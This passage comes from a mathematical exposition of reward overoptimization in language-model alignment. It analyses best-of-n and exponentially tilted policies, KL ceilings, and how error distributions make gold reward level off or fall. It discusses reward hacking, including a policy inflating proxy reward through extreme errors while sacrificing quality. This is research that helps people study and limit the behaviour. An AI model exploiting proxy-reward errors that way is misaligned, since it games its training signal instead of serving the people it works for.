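The ceiling depends only on K and on how gold reward is distributed among the reference policy's responses. A better reward model or training algorithm can bring a policy closer to the ceiling but not above it.

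Heavier tails raise the ceiling. A reward is *sub-gamma* with scale c if the logarithm is at most t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. Substituting a = t/(1 − ct) turns the bound into K/a + cK + aσ²/2, and the best a gives

gain in average R ≤ σ√(2K) + cK

Exponentially distributed rewards with mean 1 satisfy this condition with σ = c = 1. At a KL budget of 10 nats, the ceiling is 14.5, compared with 4.5 for a sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 1. With a perfect proxy, tilting would gain 12.6 and best-of-n would gain 10.6.

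The sub-Gaussian ceiling also limits the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted. In the best-of-n formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), the initial slope α cannot exceed σ√2. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it must exceed the ceiling near zero. With the coefficients used earlier, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and with σ = 1, this happens only below about 0.0001 nats, which is too small to matter in practice.

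A ceiling that rises with K cannot explain why gold reward falls. Mroueh proposes that overestimation causes the fall, and subtracts from the ceiling a term for how much the proxy overrates the responses favoured by a policy tilted towards R. If this term is at least b times that policy's KL divergence, and the two policies have similar divergences, the bound becomes σ√(2K) − bK, where σ is now the parameter of S. This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, but the decline comes entirely from assuming that overestimation grows in proportion to KL.

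### Best-of-n as a tilted policy

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·u^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n−1) ln u). It is therefore an exponentially tilted policy, with ln u as the score and n − 1 as the tilt strength. No other policy with the same KL has a higher average ln u.

The derivative formulas apply with these substitutions. If we treat n as continuous, gold reward changes at the rate Cov(R, ln u), and K changes at the rate (n−1)Var(ln u) = (n−1)/n², which is the derivative of the standard formula K = ln n − (n−1)/n.

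How closely best-of-n approaches the ideal for the actual proxy score depends on how nearly S is a linear function of ln u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when all scores are distinct and n is at least 2, the two policies coincide only if

P(S ≤ s) = exp(λ(s − b)/(n−1)) for all s up to a maximum score b

Scores with this distribution cluster just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further down. Normal scores are distributed quite differently, but best-of-n still achieves more than 90% of the ideal gain, which is exactly σ√(2K) for normal scores.

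Best-of-n can do worse than a tilted policy with the same KL divergence when a few possible responses have very uneven scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three responses, whose probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.23 nats and an average score of 0.42. A tilted policy with the same divergence averages 0.53. Best-of-10 selects by rank alone, so it returns the middle response 54% of the time, even though that response scores only slightly higher than the most common one. Tilting takes the size of that difference into account and returns the middle response 13% of the time.

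### The best possible win rate

For the win rate, only ranks matter, and best-of-n is almost ideal. The win rate is the average rank of the optimized responses, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is the one tilted by u itself. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch derived its win rate and KL divergence under the usual assumption of continuous scores:

W = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ

K = λW − ln((e^λ − 1)/λ)

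| n | K (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.91% | 90.95% |

The two policies are similar because ln u is close to u − 1 near the top of the ranking, where most of the selected responses lie.

A policy can have a high win rate on the proxy and still overoptimize it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that well-tuned best-of-n is statistically and computationally optimal for win rate under minimal conditions on the reference and reward models. But they find that it is still vulnerable to reward hacking in the same setting, and they propose a variant that provably prevents this.

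### Long responses

Best-of-n also approaches the ideal for raw scores when responses are long and their scores add up over tokens. Yang and colleagues studied a simplified language model that draws m tokens independently, with a reward equal to the sum of the token scores. They compared best-of-n at n = exp(mδ) with a tilted policy whose KL divergence is mδ. As m grows, the token frequencies in the two policies' responses converge to the same values, so their average scores per token do too. By the corollary about nearly optimal policies, this means that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy tends to zero when divided by m.

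*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. The reward must still be a sum of local contributions, which excludes rewards that depend on the response as a whole, such as whether a long argument reaches the right conclusion.

Both theorems concern the divergence per token, and the total divergence can still grow. The spread of the total score under the tilted policy is proportional to √m, while the spread of the winning score in best-of-n stays about the same as m grows. The total divergence between the two policies therefore grows roughly as ½ ln m.

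Yang and colleagues also tested single-token responses with random probabilities and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible tokens, the divergence between the best-of-n and tilted policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten tokens, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The match may be close partly because their reward is the logarithm of a random probability, and the logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the distribution for which best-of-n and tilting coincide.

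The sample count n = exp(mδ) seriously limits best-of-n in practice. Verdun and colleagues considered a reward that averages m independent token scores between 0 and 1. Raising this reward by g with best-of-n takes at least about exp(2mg²) samples. For a gain of 0.1, that is 7 samples for 100 tokens, 22,000 for 500 tokens and almost 500 million for 1,000 tokens.

Best-of-n uses KL efficiently here. The average of m such scores is sub-Gaussian with σ at most 1/(2√m), so the ceiling implies that every policy needs at least 2mg² nats for the same gain g. The difficulty is the number of samples best-of-n needs, which is about e^(K+1) to move K nats.

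Selecting token by token avoids the need for exponentially many samples. If half of the tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, drawing two candidates for each token and keeping the better one raises the average score per token from 0.5 to 0.75, however long the response is. This method requires a reward model that can judge unfinished responses, and running that model at every token can take too much compute to be practical. Verdun and colleagues also stress that real language models don't draw tokens independently and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive.

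### Sampling from the tilted policy

Khalaf and colleagues point out that generating text from the exact tilted policy one token at a time would require summing over every possible continuation. Several methods instead approximate the tilted policy by drawing complete responses from the reference policy and selecting one.

**Best-of-Poisson**, proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, is best-of-n with a random sample count. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one and uses the result as n. Averaging the rank density n·u^(n−1) over these counts gives

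(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1))

The exponential factor tilts by rank, and the factor μu + 1 changes slowly near the top. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same average score. Ordinary best-of-n is also close, with a largest gap of about 0.023 nats at n = 3. The strength of Best-of-Poisson can also be adjusted smoothly, because μ can take any positive value.

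Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality, because any score can be converted to a rank. But the conversion changes the tilted policy. Best-of-Poisson approximates the policy tilted by the rank u, which can differ considerably from the policy tilted by the original score S, the target of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

**Soft best-of-n**, the method of Verdun and colleagues, draws n responses and selects one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λS), where S is a response's score. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted policy to this method's output distribution is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. With this bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 nats takes 28 samples at λ = 1 and about 3,700 at λ = 5.

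**ExpBoN** (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) approaches the tilted policy faster than soft best-of-n. It adds an independent exponential random number with mean 1 to each λS and returns the response with the highest total. The total for a response with score S reaches λS_max, where S_max is the highest possible score, with probability exp(−λ(S_max − S)). Every total that reaches λS_max exceeds it by an amount with the same distribution, so if at least one reaches it, the winner follows the tilted policy exactly. The chance that none reaches it shrinks exponentially with n. In the uneven three-response example, at λ = 2 and n = 10, that chance is about 5%, and the divergence from the tilted policy is 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.006 for soft best-of-n.

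Approximating the tilted policy more accurately does not necessarily improve gold reward. Liu and colleagues warn that faster convergence may worsen overoptimization if the proxy is wrong. They also show that if ε differs by at most w between any two responses, the policies that ExpBoN produces from S and from R have a KL divergence of at most λw·tanh(λw/2). When w is much smaller than 1/λ, optimizing the proxy therefore produces almost the same policy as optimizing gold reward.

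### When the formulas apply

The covariance formula and the optimality result assume that the optimizer reaches the tilted policy. Practical reinforcement learning only approximates that policy and can reach a much higher KL divergence for the same proxy reward. The √K ceiling does not need this assumption because it holds for every policy.

The derivatives also assume a fixed, known score. If developers retrain the reward model during optimization, S changes, and they have to recalculate the covariance with the new scores.

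Finally, the tilted policy exists only if Z(λ) is finite. This always holds when there are finitely many possible responses, but theoretical models often treat S as continuous and unbounded. If scores are exponentially distributed with mean 1, Z(λ) is 1/(1 − λ), so the tilted policy exists only for λ below 1. If the upper tail of S follows a power law, Z(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so no tilted policy exists.

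## Why jointly Gaussian rewards never produce overoptimization

If the gold reward R and the proxy reward S are jointly Gaussian, neither best-of-n nor exponential tilting can make gold reward rise and then fall, because the gain in gold reward is always the same multiple of the gain in proxy reward.

The argument has three steps:

1. Two quantities are *jointly Gaussian* if every weighted sum of them is normally distributed. Let b = Cov(R, S)/Var(S), which makes R − bS uncorrelated with S. Uncorrelated jointly Gaussian quantities are independent, so R − bS has the same mean at every proxy score. The mean gold reward at score s is therefore a straight line in s with slope b.
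2. Best-of-n and tilting change how often each proxy score occurs, but not the mix of responses at a given score. The mean of R − bS therefore stays the same after optimization.
3. It follows that the gain in average R equals b times the gain in average S.

Average S never falls as n or λ grows, so the sign of b determines the direction of the whole curve. If b is negative, every increase in optimization strength lowers gold reward. With S = R + ε, this happens when Cov(R, ε) is below −Var(R), meaning the proxy overrates bad responses by enough to reverse the ranking. Under this model, a developer could compare the average gold reward of best-of-2 with that of a single sample and know whether gold reward will rise or fall as n grows further.

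### The exact gains

Let ρ be the correlation between R and S, and σ_R and σ_S their standard deviations, so that b = ρσ_R/σ_S. Best-of-n raises the average proxy score by σ_S·E(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Multiplying by b gives

gain in average R under best-of-n = ρσ_R · E(n)

Tilting multiplies the normal density of S by exp(λS), which moves its mean up by λσ_S² and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, so K = λ²σ_S²/2. The proxy gain is then σ_S√(2K), and

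gain in average R under tilting = ρσ_R · √(2K)

This is ρ times σ_R√(2K), the upper bound for any policy. The covariance of R and S is ρσ_Rσ_S for every λ, so it never changes sign.

Suppose gold reward has variance 1 and the proxy adds an independent normal error with variance 3. Then σ_S = 2, ρ = 0.5 and b = 0.25. At n = 1,000, E(n) is 3.24, so proxy reward rises by about 6.5, of which about 1.6 is gold reward and 4.9 is error. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples adds 1.2 points of proxy reward and 0.3 of gold reward. A perfect proxy would reach the same gold gain of 1.6 with 12 samples.

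In a scatter plot with S on the horizontal axis, these responses form a tilted ellipse whose long axis has a slope of 0.30. The mean of R at each score follows a flatter line, with a slope of 0.25. As Neyman (2023) explains in *How much do you believe your results*, the best prediction at each score has as much of the ellipse above it as below it, which is not true of the long axis.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives the same best-of-n gain from a simplified picture of a reward model. Each response is a list of normally distributed features. Gold reward is a weighted sum of features from one group, and the proxy gives these the correct weights but also gives weight to features that should not matter. (The calculation requires the two groups to be uncorrelated.) Compared with selecting by gold reward itself, best-of-n then falls short by

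(1 − ρ) · σ_R · E(n)

This shortfall grows without limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* also analyzes a pessimistic rule, which subtracts a penalty based on how far a response's irrelevant features depart from normal. The rule's shortfall has a bound that does not depend on n, so it eventually beats best-of-n. But gold reward under best-of-n keeps rising as n grows, so the model explains wasted optimization but not a decline in gold reward.

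### The regressional identity

Gao and colleagues used this model to interpret their measured curves. For a normal R and an independent normal error, they give the line as

mean of R at score s = R̄ + (s − R̄ − ε̄) · σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_ε²)

where R̄ and ε̄ are the means of R and ε, and σ_ε is the standard deviation of the error. They describe optimization as being divided between gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances, which is one part to three in the example. The resulting gap between proxy and gold reward is called *regressional Goodhart*.

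Their proof also covers non-normal errors that always lie within a small distance δ of their mean. The identity then holds at any fixed score, up to a remainder that shrinks faster than the error variance as δ goes to zero. For a fixed δ, the identity can fail at extreme scores, but this is harmless. If errors close to the upper limit are possible, the highest-scoring responses mostly have such errors, so the error barely varies at those scores and the line steepens towards a slope of 1.

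When errors are bounded, average gold reward can never drop more than 2δ below an earlier value, even if the errors depend on R. This is because average gold reward always stays within δ of average proxy reward, after correcting for the mean error, and average proxy reward never falls.

Gao and colleagues concluded that regressional Goodhart with these error distributions could not fully explain their results, because the measured gold rewards rose and then fell. They attributed most of the decline to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization moves responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where the relation between S and R changes. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, but extra words add nothing beyond some length.

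This inference still holds when results are averaged over prompts. Suppose every prompt has its own jointly Gaussian rewards, some with a negative slope. Best-of-n raises the mean true reward by ρσ_R·E(n) on each prompt, so the average gain is a constant times E(n) and cannot change direction as n grows. Under tilting with the same λ for every prompt, the gain on each prompt is λ·Cov(R, S), so the average gain is proportional to λ. Best-of-n curves are cleaner evidence than reinforcement learning curves, because practical reinforcement learning can also change the mix of responses at a given proxy score.

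In the formulas fitted by Gao and colleagues, a jointly Gaussian model under tilting corresponds to α = ρσ_R√2 and β = 0. They interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and β mostly as extremal Goodhart. The slope difference depends on the proxy's units. In the example above, dividing every proxy score by four would make the two slopes equal, although best-of-n would still select the same responses. The shortfall compared with a perfect proxy does not depend on the proxy's units.

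### Normal errors with any distribution of gold reward

The no-decline result holds even when gold reward is not normal, as long as the error is normal and independent of gold reward. With non-normal gold reward, the line becomes a curve, but it still never falls.

Let f(r) be the density of gold reward, φ the density of a normal error with mean zero, and G(s) the mean gold reward at score s. By Bayes' rule,

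G(s) = A(s)/B(s), with A(s) = ∫ r f(r) φ(s − r) dr and B(s) = ∫ f(r) φ(s − r) dr

The derivative of φ(s − r) with respect to s is φ(s − r)·(r − s)/σ_ε². Writing E[·|s] for an average over responses with score s, this gives

A′/B = (E[R²|s] − s·G)/σ_ε² and B′/B = (G − s)/σ_ε²

The slope of G is A′/B − G·B′/B. The terms containing s cancel, leaving

G′(s) = (E[R²|s] − G²)/σ_ε² = Var(R | S = s)/σ_ε²

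A variance cannot be negative, so G never falls. In the earlier example, the variance of R at a given score is 0.75, and dividing it by 3 gives the slope of 0.25.

*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) proves monotonicity by the same differentiation. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (Dytso, Poor and Shamai, 2021) traces the variance formula to Hatsell and Nolte. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the signal, which here is gold reward, so R can be discrete, skewed or unbounded. For example, if R is −1 or 1 with equal probability, G(s) = tanh(s/σ_ε²), which flattens at both ends but always rises. The paper also proves that no two distributions of R give the same curve, so with independent normal errors the curve is a straight line only if R is normal or constant.

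Another identity they discuss, usually credited to Maurice Tweedie, gives the curve without any gold labels:

G(s) = s + σ_ε² · (slope of the log density of S at s)

A developer who knew that the errors were independent and normal, and knew their variance, could therefore predict gold reward from proxy scores alone. But the prediction depends on the slope of the log density of the proxy scores, which is hard to estimate at the highest scores.

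When G never falls, neither optimization method produces overoptimization. The calibration curve Q(u) never falls either, so by the shape theorem gold reward never falls as n grows. Under tilting, Cov(R, S) equals the covariance of G(S) and S, which cannot be negative when G never falls.

### Log-concave errors

Gui and colleagues extended the result to every independent error with a *log-concave* density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards. Normal, logistic and Laplace densities qualify. The proof holds for any distribution of the gold reward R, as long as R is bounded.

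Let p be the error density and ψ(t) = −d ln p(t)/dt, the relative rate at which the density falls at error t. Differentiating G as before gives

G′(s) = −Cov(R, ψ(s − R) | S = s)

For a log-concave error density, ψ never decreases as the error grows. At a fixed score s, a higher R means a smaller error s − R, so ψ(s − R) is lower or unchanged. The covariance of R and ψ(s − R) therefore cannot be positive, so G′(s) cannot be negative. For normal errors, ψ(t) = t/σ_ε², and the formula reduces to the variance formula above.

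A bad response needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score. If ψ never decreases, each extra point of score reduces the likelihood of the larger error by at least as large a factor as that of the smaller one, so the odds never shift towards the bad response.

Gui and colleagues also ran simulations with uniformly distributed gold rewards. With normal errors, gold reward rose all the way to n = 512 at each of the six correlations they tested. With Laplace errors, it levelled off but showed no statistically supported decline.

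Log-concavity is also necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of R. For any error density that is not log-concave, Gui and colleagues prove that some gold reward with only two values makes G fall somewhere. Light tails alone are therefore not enough. Suppose half of the responses are right (R = 1) and half wrong (R = 0), and the error is a small normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. In addition, a formatting quirk unrelated to correctness appears in 5% of responses and adds three points. The scores then form four well-separated groups:

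| Score near | Share of responses | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1 |

Accuracy under best-of-n rises from 50% to 87% at n = 5, falls to 75% at n = 27, and then recovers to 93% at n = 100. The error is independent of R and has tails as light as a normal distribution's, but its density has two peaks. Between n = 5 and n = 27, more samples mostly replace right answers that lack the quirk with wrong answers that have it. Beyond that, right answers that have the quirk increasingly replace the wrong ones.

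### Which premises can fail

Additivity is true by definition, since ε is S − R. The real assumptions are about how ε behaves, and they need to hold only after some increasing transformation of the proxy score. If a reward model squashes its scores into the range from 0 to 1, the error in the squashed score may depend on R even though the error in the original score does not. Best-of-n gives the same gold reward either way. Tilting gives a different policy, but gold reward still never falls, because the mean gold reward at a given score never falls as the score rises.

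If the rewards are jointly Gaussian, ε and R need not be independent, since the straight-line argument allows them to be correlated. The argument does not allow their relationship to change with the score, as it does in extremal Goodhart. Without joint Gaussianity, the conclusion depends mostly on independence, and biases towards length or agreement with the user make independence doubtful. An error that depends on visible traits of a response is independent of R only if those traits are unrelated to quality.

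Joint Gaussianity requires the error to have the same variance among good and bad responses. If bad responses have more variable errors, gold reward can fall below the level of random selection even when the errors are normally distributed.

R and S can each be normally distributed without being jointly Gaussian. Let S be standard normal, and set R = S when S lies between −2 and 2 and R = −S otherwise. By symmetry R is also standard normal, and its correlation with S is 0.48, almost the same as in the first example. The proxy equals the gold reward for 95% of responses. A jointly Gaussian pair with this correlation would gain about 1.2 points of gold reward at n = 100. Here gold reward peaks at 0.65 at n = 6 and falls to −2.1 at n = 100, because the 2.3% of responses with the highest proxy scores have the lowest gold rewards. Histograms of R and S would look normal, and only the mean of R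 among the top-scoring responses would reveal the problem.

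## Errors that make true reward level off or fall

Independent normal errors make optimization less effective but never make gold reward fall. Theorists have studied two kinds of error that can make it fall: heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, and errors that depend on how good the response is.

### Three outcomes for independent errors

If the gold reward R is bounded and the error ε is independent of it, the extent to which a high score favours better responses depends on ψ(t), the relative rate at which the error density falls at t. A response with one more point of gold reward needs less error to reach a high score s, and that smaller error is more likely by a factor of about e^ψ(s).

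Gui and colleagues proved that at the top of the ranking only the limit of ψ matters. If ψ(t) approaches a value c as t grows, then

Q(u) → E₀[R·e^(cR)] / E₀[e^(cR)] as u → 1

where E₀ is an average under the reference policy. The right-hand side is the average gold reward of a policy tilted by R itself with strength c. Best-of-n has the same limit as n grows. There are three cases:

- **c is infinite.** For normal errors, ψ grows without limit, and gold reward approaches its maximum.
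- **c is positive and finite.** Laplace errors with scale b have a density proportional to exp(−|t|/b), so c = 1/b. Gold reward levels off between the reference average and the maximum.
- **c is zero.** For power-law and lognormal errors, an extreme score says almost nothing about R, and gold reward returns to the reference average.

When answers are either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), the odds that an answer with score s is right are the reference odds times p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the error density. For Laplace errors with scale 1, this ratio is e at every score above 1. If half of the reference answers are right, accuracy at those scores is e/(1 + e) = 73.1%, and drawing more samples cannot raise it.

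The next table compares this case with normal errors of the same variance and with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has power-law tails. In all three cases, half of the reference answers are right.

| n | Normal, variance 2 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student's t, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 73.0% | 73% |
| 100 | 86% | 73.1% | 66% |
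| 1,000 | 92% | 73.1% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 73.1% | 54% |
| Limit | 100% | 73.1% | 50% |

At n = 10 the three columns are almost the same, so a small experiment could not distinguish them. With Student's t errors, the remaining gain eventually shrinks as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. A smaller ν means heavier tails, which make the gain shrink faster. Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for this right-or-wrong example as 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the errors barely changed these values, so the shape of the tail determines where the peak lies, while the scale mostly affects its height.

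They also simulated best-of-n up to n = 512, with gold rewards distributed uniformly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. They tested nine error models, each at six correlations between proxy and gold reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. Gold reward clearly fell in 24 of the 54 combinations: all those with Student's t errors and ν between 2.5 and 6, and no others. For ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30. For ν = 30, gold reward was still rising at n = 512 at every correlation, although it must eventually return to zero. A higher correlation therefore delays and reduces the decline, but the tail of the error distribution determined whether gold reward clearly fell by n = 512.

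Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to bring gold reward back to the reference average. If one response in a million gets a power-law error and the rest get normally distributed ones, the highest scores eventually all come from the rare group. This takes much more optimization than it would if every error were heavy-tailed.

### Gold rewards without a maximum

These limits assume that gold reward has a maximum. Without one, the outcome depends on whether gold reward or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The correlation between proxy and gold reward among the selected responses approached 1 when gold reward and error both followed power laws and gold reward had the heavier tail. It became negative when the error had the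 heavier tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that, for a bounded gold reward and a power-law error, further selection became harmful much sooner, once the selected fraction was of the same order as σ_ε/σ_R, the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the gold reward's. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.99, this ratio is 0.14, so the decline would start near the top 14% of responses. A proxy score well above the maximum gold reward requires an unusually large error, which a response of any quality can have.

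### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Increase the probabilities of all responses scoring above t by a common factor, so that together they have probability q = a/t, where a is a constant.
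3. Reduce the probabilities of all other responses by a common factor.

The favoured responses each score more than t, so they add at least about q·t = a to the average score, however rare they are. Most of the KL divergence comes from making them more common:

K ≈ q · ln( q / P(S > t) )

Suppose P(S > s) = s⁻³ for scores above 1, and a = 10. These are the results:

| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t | Gain in average S | K (nats) |
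|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The cost K goes to zero because ln(1/P(S > t)) grows more slowly than t for a heavy tail, while q shrinks as 1/t. With an exponential tail, P(S > t) = e^(−t), and the cost approaches a, measured in nats, instead of zero. With a normal tail, the cost grows with t. The proxy gain becomes unlimited if a increases slowly with t. If q = t^(−0.8), for example, the average score grows roughly as t^0.2 and K still goes to zero.

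Gold reward hardly changes. If it is sub-Gaussian, no policy can raise it by more than σ√(2K), which is 0.024 standard deviations for the last row of the table. Kwa and colleagues use the name *catastrophic Goodhart* for this outcome, in which proxy reward is enormous but gold reward is no better than before optimization. Despite the name, the theorem describes wasted optimization, not answers that become worse than the reference policy's. It doesn't require the error to be independent of gold reward.

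The construction works for language models because it changes the probabilities of complete responses using only their scores, and next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over complete responses. If response length is limited, there are finitely many responses, so the scores have a maximum and are not strictly heavy-tailed. The result still matters if the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve up to a large enough maximum.

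The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL are more likely to both grow under a fixed KL penalty, which might still allow gold reward to improve. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a target. In that case, a policy can raise its average proxy score by making rare errors more extreme, and it gains more by giving up quality than by making those errors less frequent.

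Kwa and colleagues found a similar split when they modelled optimization as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average gold reward returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, average gold reward grows without limit.

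### Tilting with independent errors

For exponential tilting, independence has a simple consequence. The tilt factor splits into two parts:

exp(λS) = exp(λR) · exp(λε)

If R and ε are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent under the tilted policy, and R has the same distribution as if the policy were tilted by R alone. Gold reward at a given λ is therefore the same as with a perfect proxy, and it never falls as λ increases, whatever the error distribution.

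The errors instead limit how large λ can be and increase the KL divergence. For Laplace errors with scale b, the normalizing constant is finite only when λ is below 1/b. In the example with right and wrong answers and b = 1, a tilt of λ = 0.9 gives an accuracy of 71.1% and a KL divergence of 7.0 nats. Only 0.09 nats of this come from making right answers more common, and the rest come from making large errors more common. As the allowed KL divergence grows, λ approaches 1 and accuracy approaches 73.1%, the same ceiling as for best-of-n. With heavy-tailed errors, no positive λ is possible, which corresponds to true reward returning to the reference average.

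This ceiling contradicts a guarantee by Kwa and colleagues. By their Theorem 4, if gold reward has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed, the optimal policy's gold reward goes to infinity as the KL penalty weight 1/λ goes to zero. They add in their discussion that the error must be independent of gold reward. But their definition of a light tail includes exactly exponential tails, such as those of Laplace errors with scale b, for which λ must stay below 1/b. If gold reward is normal with standard deviation σ_R, tilting by λ raises its average by λσ_R², so the gain stays below σ_R²/b. When the penalty weight is b or less, the objective has no finite maximum, so the optimal policy assumed by the theorem does not exist.

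The conclusion does hold if the errors are independent and Z(λ) is finite for every λ, as it is when gold rewards and errors are normally distributed. The average of R then grows without limit as the tilt gets stronger.

### Errors that vary more for bad responses

Independent errors can eliminate all the gains of best-of-n, but they cannot make it worse than choosing at random. If a response's gold reward rises while its error and its competitors' scores stay fixed, its score also rises, so it is at least as likely to win as before. Winning therefore cannot be negatively correlated with gold reward, which means V(n) is never below V(1).

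This protection disappears when the error depends on gold reward, even if every error is normal. Suppose the error at gold reward r has mean zero and standard deviation σ(r). The density of score s among responses with gold reward r is then proportional to

(1/σ(r)) · exp( −(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²) )

The exponent contains the terms −s²/(2σ(r)²) and sr/σ(r)². At extreme scores the first term dominates, and it depends on r only through σ(r), the spread of the error. The highest scores therefore come from the responses with the most variable errors, regardless of quality. Gui and colleagues proved that if one level of gold reward has a larger error spread than all others, V(n) approaches that level as n grows. If that level is below the reference average, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing a response at random.

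A test of this used errors that varied about seven times as much for the worst responses as for the best. Gold reward had mean zero and a maximum of 1.73.

- At a correlation of 0.5, gold reward peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at n = 512. This is more than the maximum, so the final value was below that of random selection.
- At a correlation of 0.8, it peaked at n = 32 and fell by 0.60, even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.
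- At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, there was no clear decline by n = 512.

When the researchers instead made the errors most variable for the best responses, gold reward was highest at n = 512 in all six cases.

Making some errors smaller can also reduce the gold reward that selection achieves. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, gold reward R is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 if R lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is exactly right about the best responses. If every response had an independent error of this size, average gold reward would grow without limit as selection got stricter. Here it approaches a finite limit, because excellent responses no longer receive the large positive errors that some mediocre ones do. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1. Extreme scores come almost entirely from responses with R between −1 and 1, and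 among those the error is normal and independent of R, so stricter selection pushes R towards the top of that range.

### Right and wrong answers with different spreads

When answers are either right or wrong, a model of errors of this kind needs only a few parameters. Yano and colleagues assume that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w.

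The means determine the initial direction. Best-of-2 beats a single sample if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half of the time, which is true when μ_c > μ_w. The spreads determine the final outcome. If σ_c > σ_w, accuracy approaches 100%, and if σ_w > σ_c, it approaches zero. With equal spreads, the higher mean wins. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when

μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c

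V(n) has only one peak. The log of the ratio between the two densities is quadratic in the score, and when σ_w > σ_c, it rises to a single maximum and then falls. The calibration curve has the same shape, so by the shape theorem V(n) cannot turn more than once.

To estimate where accuracy turns, Yano and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln n) for the highest of n standard normal draws. The highest correct and incorrect scores are then equal when

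μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. With the same difference in means, but standard deviations that differ by 0.25, n* is about 2,981. A modest error in either gap can change n* this much because the ratio of the gaps is squared and then exponentiated, which matters if n* is used as a stopping rule.

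Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum, although it agreed well with the best n in their simulations. The two can differ considerably. Suppose half of the answers are correct, with μ_c = 1, σ_c = 1, μ_w = 0 and σ_w = 1.4, so that n* is 23:

| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 23 | 64% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at about n = 7. It starts to fall when an additional sample is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. This happens long before the highest score among wrong answers reaches the highest among right ones. The two become equal later than n*, because √(2 ln n) overestimates the highest score. With the exact expected maximum, they are equal when there are about 100 answers of each kind, or n ≈ 200, and accuracy is then back to about 50%.

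The formula also ignores p, the share of correct answers. Yano and colleagues tried a version that replaces n with np for correct answers and n(1 − p) for incorrect ones, but it made little difference to their method's accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to other distributions. Gui and colleagues show that accuracy at the top of the ranking depends on the ratio of the score densities of right and wrong answers there. If wrong answers have a heavier tail, they eventually outnumber right answers at the top, even if right answers usually score higher. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread predominates. A difference in average score determines which group predominates only when tail shape and spread are both equal.

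### How error and gold reward are linked

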